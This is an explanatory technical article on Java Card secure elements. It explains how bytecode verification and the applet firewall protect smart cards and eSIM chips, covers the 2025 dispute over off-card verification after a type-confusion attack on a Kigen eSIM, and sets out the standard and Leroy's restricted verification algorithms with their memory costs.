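# Smart-card virtual machines under attack: bytecode verification, type confusion and fault injection

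## What a secure element is and how a program gets onto it

A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores secret keys and runs programs. Bank cards, SIM cards, electronic passports and many phones contain one. *Bytecode verification on Java smart cards* (Leroy, 2002) explains that traditionally each card ran a single program, which its maker had written for that particular hardware and which nobody could change after issue. Java Card, a cut-down version of the Java platform, lets one chip run programs, called applets, from several parties and accept new ones while the card is already in use. Oracle, which owns Java, publishes the specifications. The current version is 3.2, and Oracle's *Java Card Specification Release Notes* (2026) add two cryptographic functions to it in preview form.

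Anyone who designs or evaluates such a chip needs to know whether it can accept new programs without compromising what it protects. Proposals for governing AI chips assume that it can. They would put a protected component, the guarantee processor, beside the AI accelerator to check whether people use the accelerator within rules that an authority could update after sale.

### The chip and what it guards

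A secure element is a very small but complete computer. It has a processor, ports for talking to a card reader or phone, working memory (RAM) that is erased when the power goes off, and permanent memory. *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard*, a July 2025 post on the blog of the telecoms engineer Harald Welte, describes typical hardware as an ARM SC000 or SC300 processor core, tens of kilobytes of RAM and hundreds of kilobytes of flash. According to Leroy, a typical card in 2001 had only one or two kilobytes of RAM. Secure elements usually also have sensors that detect abnormal voltage, temperature or light, so that the chip can stop when someone disturbs it.

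The card draws its power from the reader, and its owner can pull it out halfway through a payment, so the software has to handle sudden power loss as a routine event. An applet's objects are stored in permanent memory and survive each power cut. On the next start, the card either completes the interrupted operation or returns to a safe state.

Oracle's *Java Card System* (2024) gives the fullest list of what the chip protects. It is a protection profile, a template of security requirements that laboratories test products against. The list includes cryptographic keys, PINs, and the applets' code and private data. The attacker may be the card's lawful owner, who would gain by raising the credit balance on it. The list also includes internal bookkeeping, such as the position of the next instruction, the class of each object, the length of each array and the identity of the applet that owns each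 object. This bookkeeping has no value to a thief in itself, but the card's other protections depend on it, so an applet that can rewrite an array's length or an object's owner can bypass those protections to obtain a key.

### The virtual machine

An applet consists of bytecode, a set of instructions simpler and more uniform than the machine code that the chip's processor runs directly. A program on the card called the virtual machine reads and carries out these instructions one at a time, so the same applet can run on chips from different makers. Leroy also gives a security reason for using bytecode. It works with references to objects instead of the memory addresses used in machine code, and an applet can reach the hardware only through a fixed library of system functions that check each request.

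Each time a method (a named routine in the program) starts, the virtual machine creates a work area for it with two parts. The local variables are numbered slots for the method's arguments and intermediate values. The operand stack is a pile of values that instructions use to pass data to later instructions. To add two numbers, the bytecode pushes both onto the stack, and the add instruction removes them and pushes their sum.

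Larger pieces of data are objects. Each object belongs to a class, which defines its fields, and the program accesses the object through a reference, a value the virtual machine uses to find it in memory. An array is an object that holds a sequence of elements of the same type, and the virtual machine stores its length with it. To read an element, the bytecode pushes the reference and then an index, and the load instruction checks the index against the stored length before fetching the element.

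The virtual machine does not have to label the values on its stack as numbers or references. *The Java Virtual Machine Specification* (1995), which described the parent platform, left simple values unlabelled and relied on the instruction to determine their type. For example, one instruction adds integers and another adds floating-point numbers, and each treats the bits it finds as its own type. Omitting the labels saves memory and time, but it also means that an instruction that expects a reference will use a number as one unless something has already ruled that out.

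### One applet from source code to use

Suppose an airline wants to put its loyalty scheme on a bank's payment card. GlobalPlatform, an industry body, standardises how the parties manage a card's contents, and its *Card Specification v2.3.1* (2018) names their roles. The bank is the card issuer, which owns the card and is responsible for its behaviour. The airline is the application provider and is responsible for its applet's behaviour. A third body, the controlling authority, may enforce a security policy independently of both.

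The airline's developer writes the applet in Java and compiles it into ordinary class files. The compiler enforces Java's rules, including its type rules, but a card cannot rely on those checks because anyone can edit the class files afterwards or write bytecode without a compiler.

Next the developer runs a converter, which checks the class files and packs them into a CAP file, the compact format that cards accept. The converter replaces the names of fields and methods with numbers. If other applets will use part of the code, it also writes an export file that describes the public interface of that part. The export file never runs on the card, but tools need it later to convert and check any code that uses the package. Whoever builds the converter decides how thoroughly it checks its input.

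The check that matters most for security comes now. A verification authority runs the CAP file through a bytecode verifier, a program that examines the code without executing it and rejects code that breaks the type rules. Among the properties that Oracle requires it to establish are these:

- every instruction is a legal one and receives operands of the kind it expects;
- the operand stack never overflows or runs empty;
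- no jump leaves the current method;
- no instruction turns a number into a reference;
- code outside a class does not touch the parts that the class declares private.

The authority must also use export files that match the packages on the card. Otherwise, it checks the applet against a different interface from the one the applet will use. Oracle insists on the latest version of the verifier with good reason, since the release notes for its tools record fixes for security flaws in the verifier.

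Verifying a file on an outside computer does not protect the card if somebody alters the file on its way there. So the authority signs the CAP file, and the card checks the signature before it installs the applet. GlobalPlatform calls this check DAP verification. A security domain, which is a component on the card that holds keys for one outside party, performs the check. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the authority signed, but the card cannot check whether the authority ran the verifier properly, or at all.

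Before the file is loaded, the bank's system and the card authenticate each other with loading keys, the secret keys that authorise someone to install applets. The card then checks that nothing on it already uses the same identifier, that the security domain responsible exists and that there is enough memory, according to *GlobalPlatform C Library and GPShell*, the documentation of an open-source loading tool. The file is usually too big for one message, so the bank's system sends it in several, which Oracle's *Supported GlobalPlatform Features* describes as sequentially numbered load commands. Only the bank holds the loading keys for a payment card, but several operators may each hold some of the keys for an eSIM chip, which downloads mobile subscriptions as software.

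The installer, a component of the card's software, links the applet. It replaces the indirect references in the file with direct ones and allocates memory for the applet's static fields, which belong to a class rather than to any one object. It also makes sure that every package the applet relies on is already on the card. Unlike desktop Java, Java Card cannot load more classes while a program runs, so a verifier can examine all of the code in advance.

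Installation creates a working copy of the applet. The card's runtime environment, the system software around the virtual machine, calls the applet's install method once. That method creates the objects the applet will need and registers the applet under an identifier. If the method fails before registering the applet, the runtime environment undoes the method's changes to permanent memory. Oracle requires that a new installation not change the code or data of other applets.

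After that, the applet waits until a terminal at the airport sends a select command with the applet's identifier. The runtime environment then calls the applet's select method, which can reject the selection. If the method accepts, the runtime environment passes each later command to the applet's process method, and the virtual machine makes its run-time checks as the bytecode executes.

Of these checks, the card itself performs those on the signature, identifiers, memory, links and running code. In this arrangement, it does not check types before the applet runs but relies on the result of a check done on somebody else's computer. Leroy objected in 2002 that this makes the card's security depend partly on outside tools. Oracle's *Java Card System Multi-Assurance PP Configuration* (2025), an add-on to the protection profile, still covers cards whose applets are verified elsewhere.

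### Why type rules protect memory

Types catch programming mistakes, but a card also relies on them to stop applets from reading data that isn't theirs. Suppose a method pushes the number 4,660 onto the stack, then an index, and then executes the instruction that reads an element of a byte array. This is ill-typed code, bytecode that breaks the type rules, here by using a number as a reference. A virtual machine without further defences goes to the place in memory that 4,660 refers to and reads the bytes where an array would keep its length. It still does the bounds check, but it compares the index with a meaningless length. If that length happens to be large, the applet can read data that belongs to another applet or to the card's system software.

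Type rules exclude this by ensuring that wherever they expect a reference to an object of some class, the slot holds either null (the value for "no object") or a genuine reference to an object of that class. This property holds when a method starts, because the caller had to pass arguments of the declared types, and every permitted instruction preserves it. Arithmetic produces only numbers, and new references come only from instructions or system functions that create objects or supply existing ones. A field access therefore falls inside the object, since the class fixes where each field lies, and an array access falls inside the array as long as the index is in range. A well-typed applet is thus memory safe, meaning that it can reach only objects that it created or that other code passed to it or left accessible to it.

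Mostowski and Poll pointed out in *Malicious Code on Java Card Smartcards* (2008) that type safety lets an evaluator make guarantees about one piece of code without reviewing everything else on the same machine. Without type safety, a laboratory that had approved the bank's payment applet would have to review it again each time the airline changed its loyalty scheme. The argument assumes that the virtual machine has no errors of its own and that the bytes that run are the ones the verifier examined.

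Some checks have to wait until the applet runs, however good the verifier is, because they depend on values rather than types. An array index may arrive in a command from the terminal, so the virtual machine can compare it with the array's length only then. A field may hold an object or null depending on what the applet did in an earlier session. A downcast takes a reference of a general type and treats the object it points to as a more specific type. The verifier can't determine which object that will be, so the virtual machine has to record the class of every object and check it when the cast runs. A defensive virtual machine also checks types at every instruction, which makes it slower and uses more memory.

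### What the applet firewall adds

Well-typed applets can still harm each other. If the bank's programmer carelessly declares a field public, the airline's applet may read it without breaking any type rule, so a verifier will not reject that applet. Java Card therefore has an applet firewall, a set of run-time checks that stop one applet from using objects that belong to another.

Oracle's *Java Card Platform Runtime Environment Specification, Classic Edition* (2021) describes the mechanism. Every CAP file that contains applets gets its own context, and every object is assigned the context in which it was created. Whenever an instruction reads or writes a field or an array element, or calls a method on an object, the virtual machine compares the object's context with the active context. If they differ, it refuses the access and throws a security exception. An applet can offer a service to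 others through a shareable interface, which declares the methods they may call. The runtime environment has a privileged context that can access all the others.

Applets from the same CAP file share a context, so the firewall does not separate them. The virtual machine also cannot check contexts when code reads a static field, because static fields belong to classes, which have no context. An object found through such a field keeps its usual protection. Designers who want to isolate two applets should therefore ship them in separate files, and reviewers should check public static fields carefully.

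Oracle's documents are inconsistent about how well the firewall protects against ill-typed code. Oracle states in the runtime specification that the firewall still protects objects if incorrect code gets onto the card, but concedes in the protection profile that it cannot fully isolate applets unless the loaded code meets conditions that a bytecode verifier can check. It is safer to rely on the profile, because the firewall must follow a reference to find an object's owner, and if an applet has forged that reference, the result may be as meaningless as the array length in the earlier example. Mostowski and Poll judged the firewall a useful second barrier against certain attacks, such as when an applet obtains a genuine reference to an object it does not own, but no substitute for verification.

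Attackers can target these defences in three broad ways. A logical attack uses only software, typically a hostile applet that exploits missing verification or an error in the virtual machine. Fault injection disturbs the chip with light, voltage or electromagnetic pulses to make it compute incorrectly. In a combined attack, the attacker loads a specially written applet that passes verification, then injects a fault while it runs so that the card executes ill-typed code that was never verified.

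## Deciding who may load programs and where they are checked

The airline's applet reached the bank's card safely only because someone ran the verifier and the card relied on that party's assurance. A designer has to decide early whether to accept such a dependence, since the decision affects how much memory the chip needs, who must hold keys and what goes wrong if a key-holder is careless. The designer must choose who may load programs once the chip has left the factory and which machine checks them.

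### Four arrangements

On a closed card, the maker installs every program before issue and then permanently disables loading. An outsider cannot install a hostile applet, so type checking matters only in the factory. *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025), guidance from the mobile operators' industry body GSMA, recommends verification even for applets that the chip's own manufacturer develops or installs. Nobody can add a service to a closed card or replace a faulty applet later. The maker must also be certain that loading is off. Even then, a chip that refuses all applets may accept new code through an operating system update. GSMA's technical specification recommends that eSIM chips support such updates and leaves the mechanism to manufacturers, according to *eSIM security*, the project page of Adam Gowdiak's research company, Security Explorations.

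The airline example uses signed code with off-card verification. The main advantage of this arrangement is that it saves work. An ordinary computer runs the verifier, and the chip only has to check a signature. If somebody finds an error in the verifier, the verification authority replaces its own copy and rechecks the applets it has approved, without updating millions of chips in the field. However, the card's safety depends on the authority running a current verifier with the right export files, and on everyone who holds a signing or loading key keeping it secret. The card can observe neither. If the card requires only loading keys and not an authority's signature, every holder of those keys is in effect a verification authority, whether or not it has ever run a verifier.

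A card with its own verifier rejects ill-typed code no matter who sent it. Leroy designed such a verifier, which the company Trusted Logic sold, and it let cards run unsigned applets safely without slowing them down. The developer first uses a desktop tool to rewrite the applet into a form the small verifier can handle. Nobody has to trust that tool, because the card checks every applet it receives, and a faulty or malicious rewrite at worst produces an applet that the card refuses. A defensive virtual machine is similarly independent of who sent the code. The card's maker still has to get the verifier right, since any error in it would be on every card already sold. The verifier also takes up scarce memory.

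On-card verification also doesn't determine whose applets should be allowed on the card. A type-correct applet on a SIM can request the phone's location and send it out by text message without showing the user anything. A verifier would accept this applet because it breaks no type rule, so even a card with a perfect verifier would probably still use loading keys.

The remaining option is to allow no downloadable bytecode. Outside parties send the chip only data, such as keys, telephone numbers or spending limits, and programs written by the maker interpret it. Unlike a closed card, the chip can still change its behaviour after sale, but only in ways the maker foresaw. There is no downloaded bytecode to verify, and an attacker cannot load an ill-typed applet. But the maker must write the interpreting programs carefully, since malformed data can trigger errors in them too, and customers are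 limited to a fixed list of functions.

### From one issuer to several hundred operators

Banks had good reason to choose off-card verification. Harald Welte points out in *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard* that only the issuing bank held the loading keys, and that the bank would also be the one to suffer if a bad applet got onto a card. He adds that the same was true of physical SIM cards, where only the operator that issued the card could install more applets. Such issuers could be expected to run the verifier out of self-interest, since skipping it would mostly put their own keys at risk.

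Few outsiders wanted to write applets. Vétillard and Marlet (2003), in *Enforcing Portability and Security Policies on Java Card Applications*, recalled that the industry had expected millions of Java developers to take up Java Card. Nearly five years after version 2.1 of the platform, much the same companies were still writing most of the applets. An issuer with a handful of known suppliers could manage verification through contracts and phone calls.

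An eSIM chip stores mobile subscriptions as profiles. Abate points out in *Advancing eSIM Applet Security* that one chip can host several profiles, each with applets from third parties, all sharing the chip's resources. Each operator holds loading keys for its own profile. If one operator loads an ill-typed applet and the virtual machine does not stop it, the applet may read the secret keys in another operator's profile. The second operator has no contract with the first, and neither it nor the phone's owner can find out whether the first operator ran a verifier.

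The number of parties is large. Security Explorations counted 44 accredited sites in July 2025 that could supply profiles to eSIM chips, and cites GSMA's figure of more than 500 mobile operators. Welte includes virtual operators, which sell subscriptions on other companies' networks, and puts the total at hundreds if not thousands of firms. Even an honest operator, he argues, may be told to load something, because each is subject to its own country's law and to pressure from its own government, including intelligence agencies. Off-card verification protects the chip only if all of them resist such pressure and none loses its keys.

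### Whose job is verification?

Gowdiak's company, Security Explorations, tested the arrangement in 2025 by using publicly known test keys to load an unverified applet onto an eSIM chip running Kigen's software. It extracted the chip's private key. It notified Oracle on 10 April, after the attack had succeeded and three months before making it public. Its *Oracle response to eUICC compromise notification* (2025) reproduces Oracle's reply of 3 July, in which Oracle denied that the attack showed a vulnerability in the Java Card specifications or in its own tools.

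Oracle argues that the virtual machine specification and the protection profile against which laboratories certify cards already require bytecode verification before an applet runs. The check may take place on or off the device, but if it is done off the device, the deployment process must ensure that nobody later alters the applet in a way that breaks the rules. Oracle considers deployment outside the scope of the Java Card specifications because it differs between markets and each market's standards bodies define it. It adds that companies that license Java Card build their own virtual machines and choose protections to suit the threats they expect. Oracle supplies a reference implementation only to illustrate how the functions behave, and its documentation warns against using it in production.

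This seems right as an account of the current documents, but verification was not always required. Lancia (2012), in *Compromission d'une application bancaire JavaCard par attaque logicielle*, wrote that it was optional up to version 2.2.2, and that this allowed attackers to load malicious applets. Even now, the requirement applies to people, and a card without its own verifier cannot enforce it.

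Oracle regarded the matter as settled by a rule in its own specification and whatever each market's standards body added, but in mobile telephony the GSMA had added no binding requirement for bytecode verification. Security Explorations' *GSMA inquiry around eUICC / eSA certification scheme* (2025) contains answers that GSMA staff gave Gowdiak six days before Oracle replied. They wrote that none of GSMA's specifications for remote provisioning (the downloading of profiles) then required it, although this was likely to change.

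Security Explorations answered Oracle's general line of defence by pointing out that an attacker can skip the verifier. Anyone who holds the loading keys can send an applet straight to the card, where only the virtual machine's own checks can stop it. The company concludes that the security of the run-time system matters and the verifier hardly does. That is correct for an attacker with keys, but too strong for a bank card whose issuer guards its keys and verifies every applet, because the verifier then catches a supplier's ill-typed applet before it reaches the card.

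Welte thinks that Oracle uses the reference implementation's status as a mere example to protect itself. He wants Oracle to demonstrate in that implementation how to verify applets on the most constrained cards, and to make each improvement once, in public, so that every maker can adopt it. Kigen's case slightly supports his view. The firm told Security Explorations that it had written its virtual machine from scratch, and conceded only that similarities to Oracle's version might have crept in inadvertently. If they did, a weakness in code that nobody is meant to deploy can still end up in a product.

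Welte argues that GSMA should either require every eSIM chip to perform full verification itself or have Java Card removed from the chips. He wants Java Card switched off on existing chips that cannot be shown to verify everything themselves, and he wants GSMA to refuse to accredit new products that depend on an outside verifier. In the longer run, he wants the industry to abandon any technology whose security depends on a check too complex for the chip itself to run. He grants that new, secret keys for test profiles close the route Gowdiak took. But anyone with commercial access to an accredited profile server can still build a profile, specify its keys and include any applet.

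Welte's argument about trust is hard to fault, but his practical argument is less certain. He reports a general assumption that many of these chips cannot run full verification, yet Leroy designed his verifier for cards with far less memory, which suggests that cost and lack of demand may have been the larger obstacles. Removing Java Card would also be difficult. Welte describes support for it as optional for an eSIM chip, while Security Explorations reads GSMA's specifications as requiring it. Even if Welte is right, many operators, as he concedes, refuse to install their profiles on a chip without it.

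Off-card verification can work without trusting every operator, because GlobalPlatform's signature check allows a card to require one authority's signature on every applet, whoever holds the loading keys. For eSIM chips, one or a few bodies would then have to examine the applets of several hundred operators, and the operators would have to accept those bodies' decisions and delays. The chip still could not confirm that the applets had been verified properly. But it would depend only on one or a few bodies that others can audit, and a stolen loading key would no longer be enough to install an unverified applet.

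Vétillard has returned to the subject too. Java Card Forum's *ENISA Lead Certification Expert reflects on JCF longevity* identifies his later job at the EU's cybersecurity agency. Security Explorations recommends his blog post on the state of Java Card security, saying it makes valid points, but this doesn't show that he shares Welte's remedy.

### A report and a list of hashes

The eSIM industry has kept to off-card verification and tried to make it more orderly. The Trusted Connectivity Alliance (TCA), a trade association, represents an estimated 98% of the eSIM hardware market. *TCA Java Card Stepping Stones*, presented in December 2025 by Veneroso, the chair of TCA's interoperability working group, describes the procedure TCA recommends for applets delivered inside a profile.

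The eSIM affected developers as well as operators. A developer used to write for one certified SIM card and follow the security guidelines that came with its certification. An applet in an eSIM profile may be installed on almost any GSMA-certified chip, so TCA merged most of the makers' guidelines into a common set. Every applet must pass verification with the latest version of Oracle's tools.

To run the verifier, the developer needs the CAP file, its export file and the export files of all the packages it uses. For verification, the CAP file must include a part called the Descriptor, which specifies how to read the other parts and gives the types of the fields and methods. The Descriptor is otherwise optional in Java Card, because a card can install and run the applet without it. The Interoperable Java Card format (IJC), a popular way for developers to pass applets to profile makers, leaves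 it out to save space.

This causes an awkward gap. The profile maker, who assembles the operator's data and applets into a profile, receives a file that Oracle's verifier cannot process. The party closest to the chip therefore cannot repeat the check. Veneroso advises the following instead:

1. The developer runs the verifier on the complete CAP file and keeps its report.
2. The developer computes a SHA-256 hash of each component. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.
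3. The developer converts the CAP file to IJC and passes it on with the report and the hashes.
4. The profile maker reads the report, computes the hashes of the components it has received and compares them with the developer's list.

If the hashes match, the profile maker knows that it holds the components on the list. This helps catch accidents, such as a developer verifying one version and shipping another, or a file being corrupted in transit.

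The hashes don't show whether those components passed the verifier. The profile maker has only the report as evidence of that, and a dishonest developer can write a clean report for an applet that failed, or attach a genuine report about a different applet. Because computing a hash takes no secret key, somebody who intercepts the delivery can also replace the applet, the hashes and the report together, and the comparison will succeed. Veneroso's slides do not call for a signature on the report or the hash list. A signature would let the profile maker establish who had vouched for the applet, but not whether they had told the truth.

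A truthful report shows that the applet passed one version of the verifier against one set of export files. The profile maker should ask which version and files the developer used, and whether the files match the packages on the chips that will receive the profile. If the developer doesn't know which chips those will be, the match depends on every chip maker having implemented the standard interfaces faithfully.

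A profile maker that doesn't want to rely on the developer's word can ask for the complete CAP file and its export files, run the verifier itself, and then convert the file to IJC. This takes some time and involves a larger file. Verification happens one step closer to the chip, but the operator and the chip now depend on the profile maker.

Fewer checks apply once the finished profile leaves its maker for the server that delivers it to phones. GSMA asks the company running that server only to inform the profile's owner that all applets in it must be verified. The owner, normally the operator, is responsible for ensuring that this happens. Security Explorations wants the server to scan applets before delivery, which would put the check at 44 sites instead of several hundred companies. But if the applets arrive without their Descriptors, the server has the same problem as the profile maker,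 so the proposal would also require a format change.

Operators can also load applets over the air after the profile is on the phone. The profile maker never handles these applets, and the hash comparison does not cover them. GSMA's guidance does cover them, again by placing a duty on the profile's owner. With TCA's own tool for loading applets onto test cards, the user has to verify the applets beforehand.

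### What is known of eSIM chips in use

Nobody has published a survey of what checks different eSIM chips perform, so the evidence consists of statements by interested parties. Security Explorations maintains that no eSIM chip does bytecode verification and that all are therefore likely to be vulnerable. It bases the first claim on the protection profiles for eSIM and Java Card, which set out what makers must do but leave them free to do more. GSMA staff rejected the second claim in their answers to Gowdiak. They wrote that some chips may have their own mechanisms that fall short of full verification but would stop some attacks and make others much harder. They also acknowledged that GSMA does not know the details of how individual chips work.

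A test by Gowdiak's company partly supports GSMA. In July 2025 the company loaded a test applet onto an eSIM chip from the German maker Giesecke+Devrient. The chip let the applet treat values of one type as another, so it had evidently not verified the code. But it stored array lengths separately from the data of other objects, and the instruction sequence that had broken Kigen's chip did not work on it directly. Although this was an initial analysis of a single model, it shows that a chip can fail to verify code without being directly vulnerable to the known attack, so an evaluator should ask a vendor about both.

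The most candid statement from a manufacturer is Kigen's *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025), which explains that the company's updated software blocks applet installation in test profiles because there was no reliable method to enforce bytecode verification. Kigen has therefore adopted the closed card for test profiles, but ordinary subscriptions still accept applets.

A list of application notes that GSMA issued in October 2025 shows that its recommendation to verify applets then applied to all active versions of its eSIM specifications. The Hacker News (2025) reported in July that the next versions, then in draft, would make verification a requirement, and Veneroso described that revision as still under way in December. The effect of the requirement will depend largely on where the check takes place. If a certificate from the operator or the developer satisfies the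 requirement, an operator acting under orders can supply one, and the chip will be no more able to refuse the applet than it is now.

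## Verifying bytecode: the algorithm and what it costs on a small chip

Whether a chip can check applets itself depends largely on its memory. By 2002 three teams had built bytecode verifiers small enough for a smart card. Around 2000 the industry had generally believed that verification needed more memory than a card had, which was true of the standard algorithm in its usual form.

### Running a program on types

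Leroy's *Java bytecode verification* traces the standard algorithm to Gosling and Yellin at Sun, the company that created Java. Almost every later verifier follows it. The verifier steps through each method much as the virtual machine would, but its stack and local variables hold types instead of values. At an instruction that adds two shorts (16-bit integers, the usual number type in Java Card), it checks that the top two stack entries are both short and replaces them with one short for the result, without computing the sum.

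Each instruction has a rule of this kind. In the examples below, the top of the stack is on the left and the dots stand for the entries beneath it.

| Instruction | Stack before | Stack after | Conditions and other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sadd` (add two shorts) | short, short, … | short, … | none |
| `aload n` (push the reference in local n) | … | type of local n, … | local n has a reference type; the stack has room |
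| `astore n` (pop a reference into local n) | T, … | … | T is a reference type; local n now has type T |
| `getfield C.f` (read field f of an object) | T, … | type of f, … | T is class C or a subclass of C |

The verifier rejects a method if the current types do not satisfy an instruction's rule. For example, it rejects a method that adds with only one entry on the stack or reads a field of a number.

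When a method calls another, the verifier takes the argument and result types from the called method's declaration instead of following the call, and verifies the called method separately. This works as long as every method passes, because then none of them can be the first to break its declaration.

### Merging types where paths meet

A conditional branch depends on a value that the verifier does not have, so it must consider both outcomes. The two paths usually join again later, and the instruction at the join may receive a different type from each. The verifier merges these types into one that covers both. This avoids analysing the rest of the method separately for every combination of outcomes, since 20 branches in a row can produce over a million combinations.

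To do this, it arranges the types in a lattice, an ordering in which any two types have a smallest type that includes both. Suppose the airline's loyalty scheme has a class Account with two subclasses, Gold and Silver. Part of the lattice looks like this:

```
⊤  (any value at all)
├── short
├── int
└── Object
    ├── Account
    │   ├── Gold
    │   └── Silver
    ├── byte[]
    └── short[]
```

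The type of null is below all the reference types, since null is acceptable wherever the code expects a reference. The bottom type, ⊥, is a subtype of every other type. The top type, ⊤, means that the slot could contain anything, so no instruction may rely on its contents.

The verifier merges two states by taking the smallest common supertype for each slot. Gold and Silver give Account, null and Gold give Gold, and short and Gold give ⊤. A local variable can have type ⊤ without causing an error, because the method may never read it again or may overwrite it before reading it. But if the two stacks have different heights, the verifier rejects the method immediately.

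The full procedure is as follows:

1. Record the types at the first instruction: an empty stack, the declared types for the method's arguments, and ⊤ for all other local variables. Put this instruction on a worklist.
2. Take any instruction off the worklist and apply its rule to the types recorded there. Reject the method if the rule does not fit.
3. Pass the resulting types to every instruction that could run next. If an instruction already has recorded types, merge the new ones into them, and reject the method if the stack heights differ.
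4. Put an instruction on the worklist if it had no record before or if the merge changed its record.
5. Accept the method when the worklist is empty.

The procedure always ends because a merge can only move a type up the lattice, which has finite height. Step 4 is needed mainly for loops. *Verified Bytecode Verifiers* (Klein and Nipkow, 2002) gives an example in which a local variable holds an integer when the method enters a loop and an object when the loop repeats. At the jump back, the verifier merges the recorded integer type with the object type to get ⊤, then repeats the analysis. The method passes because the loop always overwrites the variable before reading it.

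Interfaces complicate the lattice because a Java class can implement several of them. Two classes may share two interfaces, neither of which extends the other, and so have no single smallest common supertype. Sun's verifier treats every interface as Object. It therefore cannot verify that an object implements the interface through which the code calls it, and the virtual machine has to check this at each such call. A chip that uses Sun's algorithm needs the same run-time check.

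### One method that passes and one that fails

The following method takes a number `flag` and two accounts. It returns the points in the Gold account if `flag` is not zero, and those in the Silver account otherwise. In Java, its body would be `Account a = (flag != 0) ? gold : silver; return a.points;`. Locals 0, 1 and 2 hold the arguments and keep the types short, Gold and Silver throughout, so the last column gives only the type of local 3, which holds `a`.

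| No. | Instruction | Effect | Stack before | Local 3 before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `sload 0` | push `flag` | empty | ⊤ |
| 2 | `ifeq 5` | pop it; if it is zero, go to 5 | short | ⊤ |
| 3 | `aload 1` | push the Gold account | empty | ⊤ |
| 4 | `goto 6` | go to 6 | Gold | ⊤ |
| 5 | `aload 2` | push the Silver account | empty | ⊤ |
| 6 | `astore 3` | pop the account into local 3 | Account | ⊤ |
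| 7 | `aload 3` | push local 3 | empty | Account |
| 8 | `getfield Account.points` | replace the account with its points | Account | Account |
| 9 | `sreturn` | return the points | short | Account |

The verifier reaches instruction 6 from instruction 4 with Gold on the stack and from instruction 5 with Silver, and merges the two types into Account. Instruction 8 needs an Account, so the method passes. If the verifier had taken instruction 6 off the worklist before instruction 5, it would have analysed instructions 6 to 9 first with Gold and then again with Account, with the same result.

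If `sload 0` replaces instruction 3, it pushes `flag` again instead of the Gold account. The new instruction is legal, and so is the jump after it, since a jump does not use the value on the stack. But at instruction 6, short arrives from one path and Silver from the other. They merge to ⊤, which is not a reference type, so the rule for `astore` does not apply and the verifier rejects the method there. If the card ran this method without verifying it, instruction 8 would use the caller's number as a reference.

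The verifier also rejects some safe code. A method might store either a number or a reference in local 3, depending on `flag`, and test `flag` again before each use. Every run would be safe, but local 3 would have type ⊤ after the branches merge, so the verifier would reject any attempt to read it. More precise algorithms also reject code whose safety depends on particular values.

### Where the memory goes

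Leroy worked out how much memory the standard algorithm needs. Each type takes three bytes, one for its kind and two for details such as the class. If the stack is at most S entries deep and the method has N local variables, recording all their types takes 3S + 3N bytes. For a method without branches, the verifier needs only one such record, which it updates as it goes. Running the method takes a similar amount of memory, so a card that can run such a method can also verify it.

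With branches, the verifier has to remember the merged types at every point that a jump can reach, because another path may arrive there later. It can recompute the types at all other instructions from the ones before them. Exception handlers, the pieces of code that run when an error occurs, count as such points too. Each record needs three more bytes for its position in the code and the height of the stack. With B of these points, the memory required is

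(3S + 3N + 3) × B bytes.

In the loyalty method, S is 1, N is 4 and jumps can reach two instructions, 5 and 6, so the records take 18 × 2 = 36 bytes. Leroy's example is a moderately complex method with S = 5, N = 15 and B = 50. Each record takes 15 + 45 + 3 = 63 bytes, so all 50 take 3,150 bytes. His article gives 3,450, apparently an arithmetic error. A typical card of 2001 had one or two kilobytes of RAM, so the records alone would have needed between one and a half and three times that much.

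The memory needed to verify a method can grow faster than the method's length, because the number of branch targets generally grows in proportion to the length and the number of local variables tends to grow too. Java Card programmers often merged several methods into one to save space, which made their code harder to verify.

A card has more permanent memory than RAM, but writing to permanent memory is slow. Leroy put one write at 1 to 10 milliseconds, and verifying a single method can require hundreds or thousands of writes. A thousand writes at 5 milliseconds each would take five seconds. Permanent memory also wears out after a limited number of writes.

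The 3,150 bytes would fit comfortably in the RAM of a current eSIM chip, but its maker would still need to limit the size of methods or find a way to handle the largest ones.

### Leroy's restricted verifier

Leroy noticed that most of the records are redundant. Java compilers use the stack to evaluate expressions and normally leave it empty at the end of each statement, which is where most branches occur. They also tend to give each source variable its own slot, which then has one type throughout the method. Leroy's verifier therefore accepts a method only if the stack is empty at every branch and branch target (apart from values that the branch itself consumes) and each local variable has one type throughout.

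With these restrictions, the types are the same at every branch target, so the verifier needs only one state for the whole method. The memory required falls to 3S + 3N bytes, or 60 bytes in Leroy's example, however many branches there are.

The loyalty method breaks the rule about the stack, because instruction 4 jumps while an account is still on it. A program on the developer's computer can repair this by storing the account before the jump:

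```
 1  sload 0
 2  ifeq 6
 3  aload 1
 4  astore 3
 5  goto 8
 6  aload 2
 7  astore 3
 8  aload 3
 9  getfield Account.points
10  sreturn
```

The new version does the same thing with one extra instruction. The on-card verifier reads it from top to bottom, starting with type ⊥ for local 3. Instruction 4 raises this type to Gold, and instruction 7 merges it with Silver to give Account. Because the type changed during this pass, an instruction approved earlier might no longer be valid, so the verifier reads the method again. Nothing changes the second time, and the verifier accepts the method.

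The off-card program also ensures that each local variable slot holds only one type. A compiler may use one slot for a number in the first half of a method and for an object in the second. The program splits such a slot in two. To keep the number of slots low, it then lets values of the same type share a slot if the method never needs them at the same time.

Leroy's verifier does not check whether a method writes to a local variable before reading it, so the virtual machine must set every local variable except the arguments to null when the method starts. Code that reads a variable too early then gets null rather than a leftover value that could act as a forged reference, and every instruction that uses a reference already tests for null.

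Giving each local variable one type also removes the most troublesome part of the standard verifier, which is handling subroutines. In Java bytecode, a subroutine is a block of code that several places in a method share. Variables that the subroutine never touches may have different types depending on where it was called from, and an ordinary merge would make those variables unusable afterwards. Standard verifiers prevent this with an additional analysis, which Leroy's verifier doesn't need because each variable has the same type throughout the method.

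He tested the transformation on eight packages with about 35 kilobytes of code in total:

- The code shrank by 0.1% overall. The worst package grew by 2.3% and the best shrank by 4.4%, because the program also removed inefficiencies that the compiler had left.
- The number of local variables fell by 4.5%.
- Of about 350 methods, 15 grew by more than 10%, and one small method grew by 75%.

On a larger sample, the 1.5 megabytes of code in desktop Java's standard library, the code grew by 0.7%.

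The verifier took 9 kilobytes when compiled for the AVR, a processor common in smart cards, and 4.5 kilobytes in a hand-written version for another chip. Its working data fitted in 100 bytes of RAM. Each pass takes time proportional to the length of the code, and most methods need two passes. On average, the verifier examined each instruction 1.6 times. Leroy estimated that it would take about one second per kilobyte of bytecode on a typical card processor, but his only precise speed measurements were on a PC, where a kilobyte took 1.5 milliseconds. A company that had licensed the verifier was still putting it on a card.

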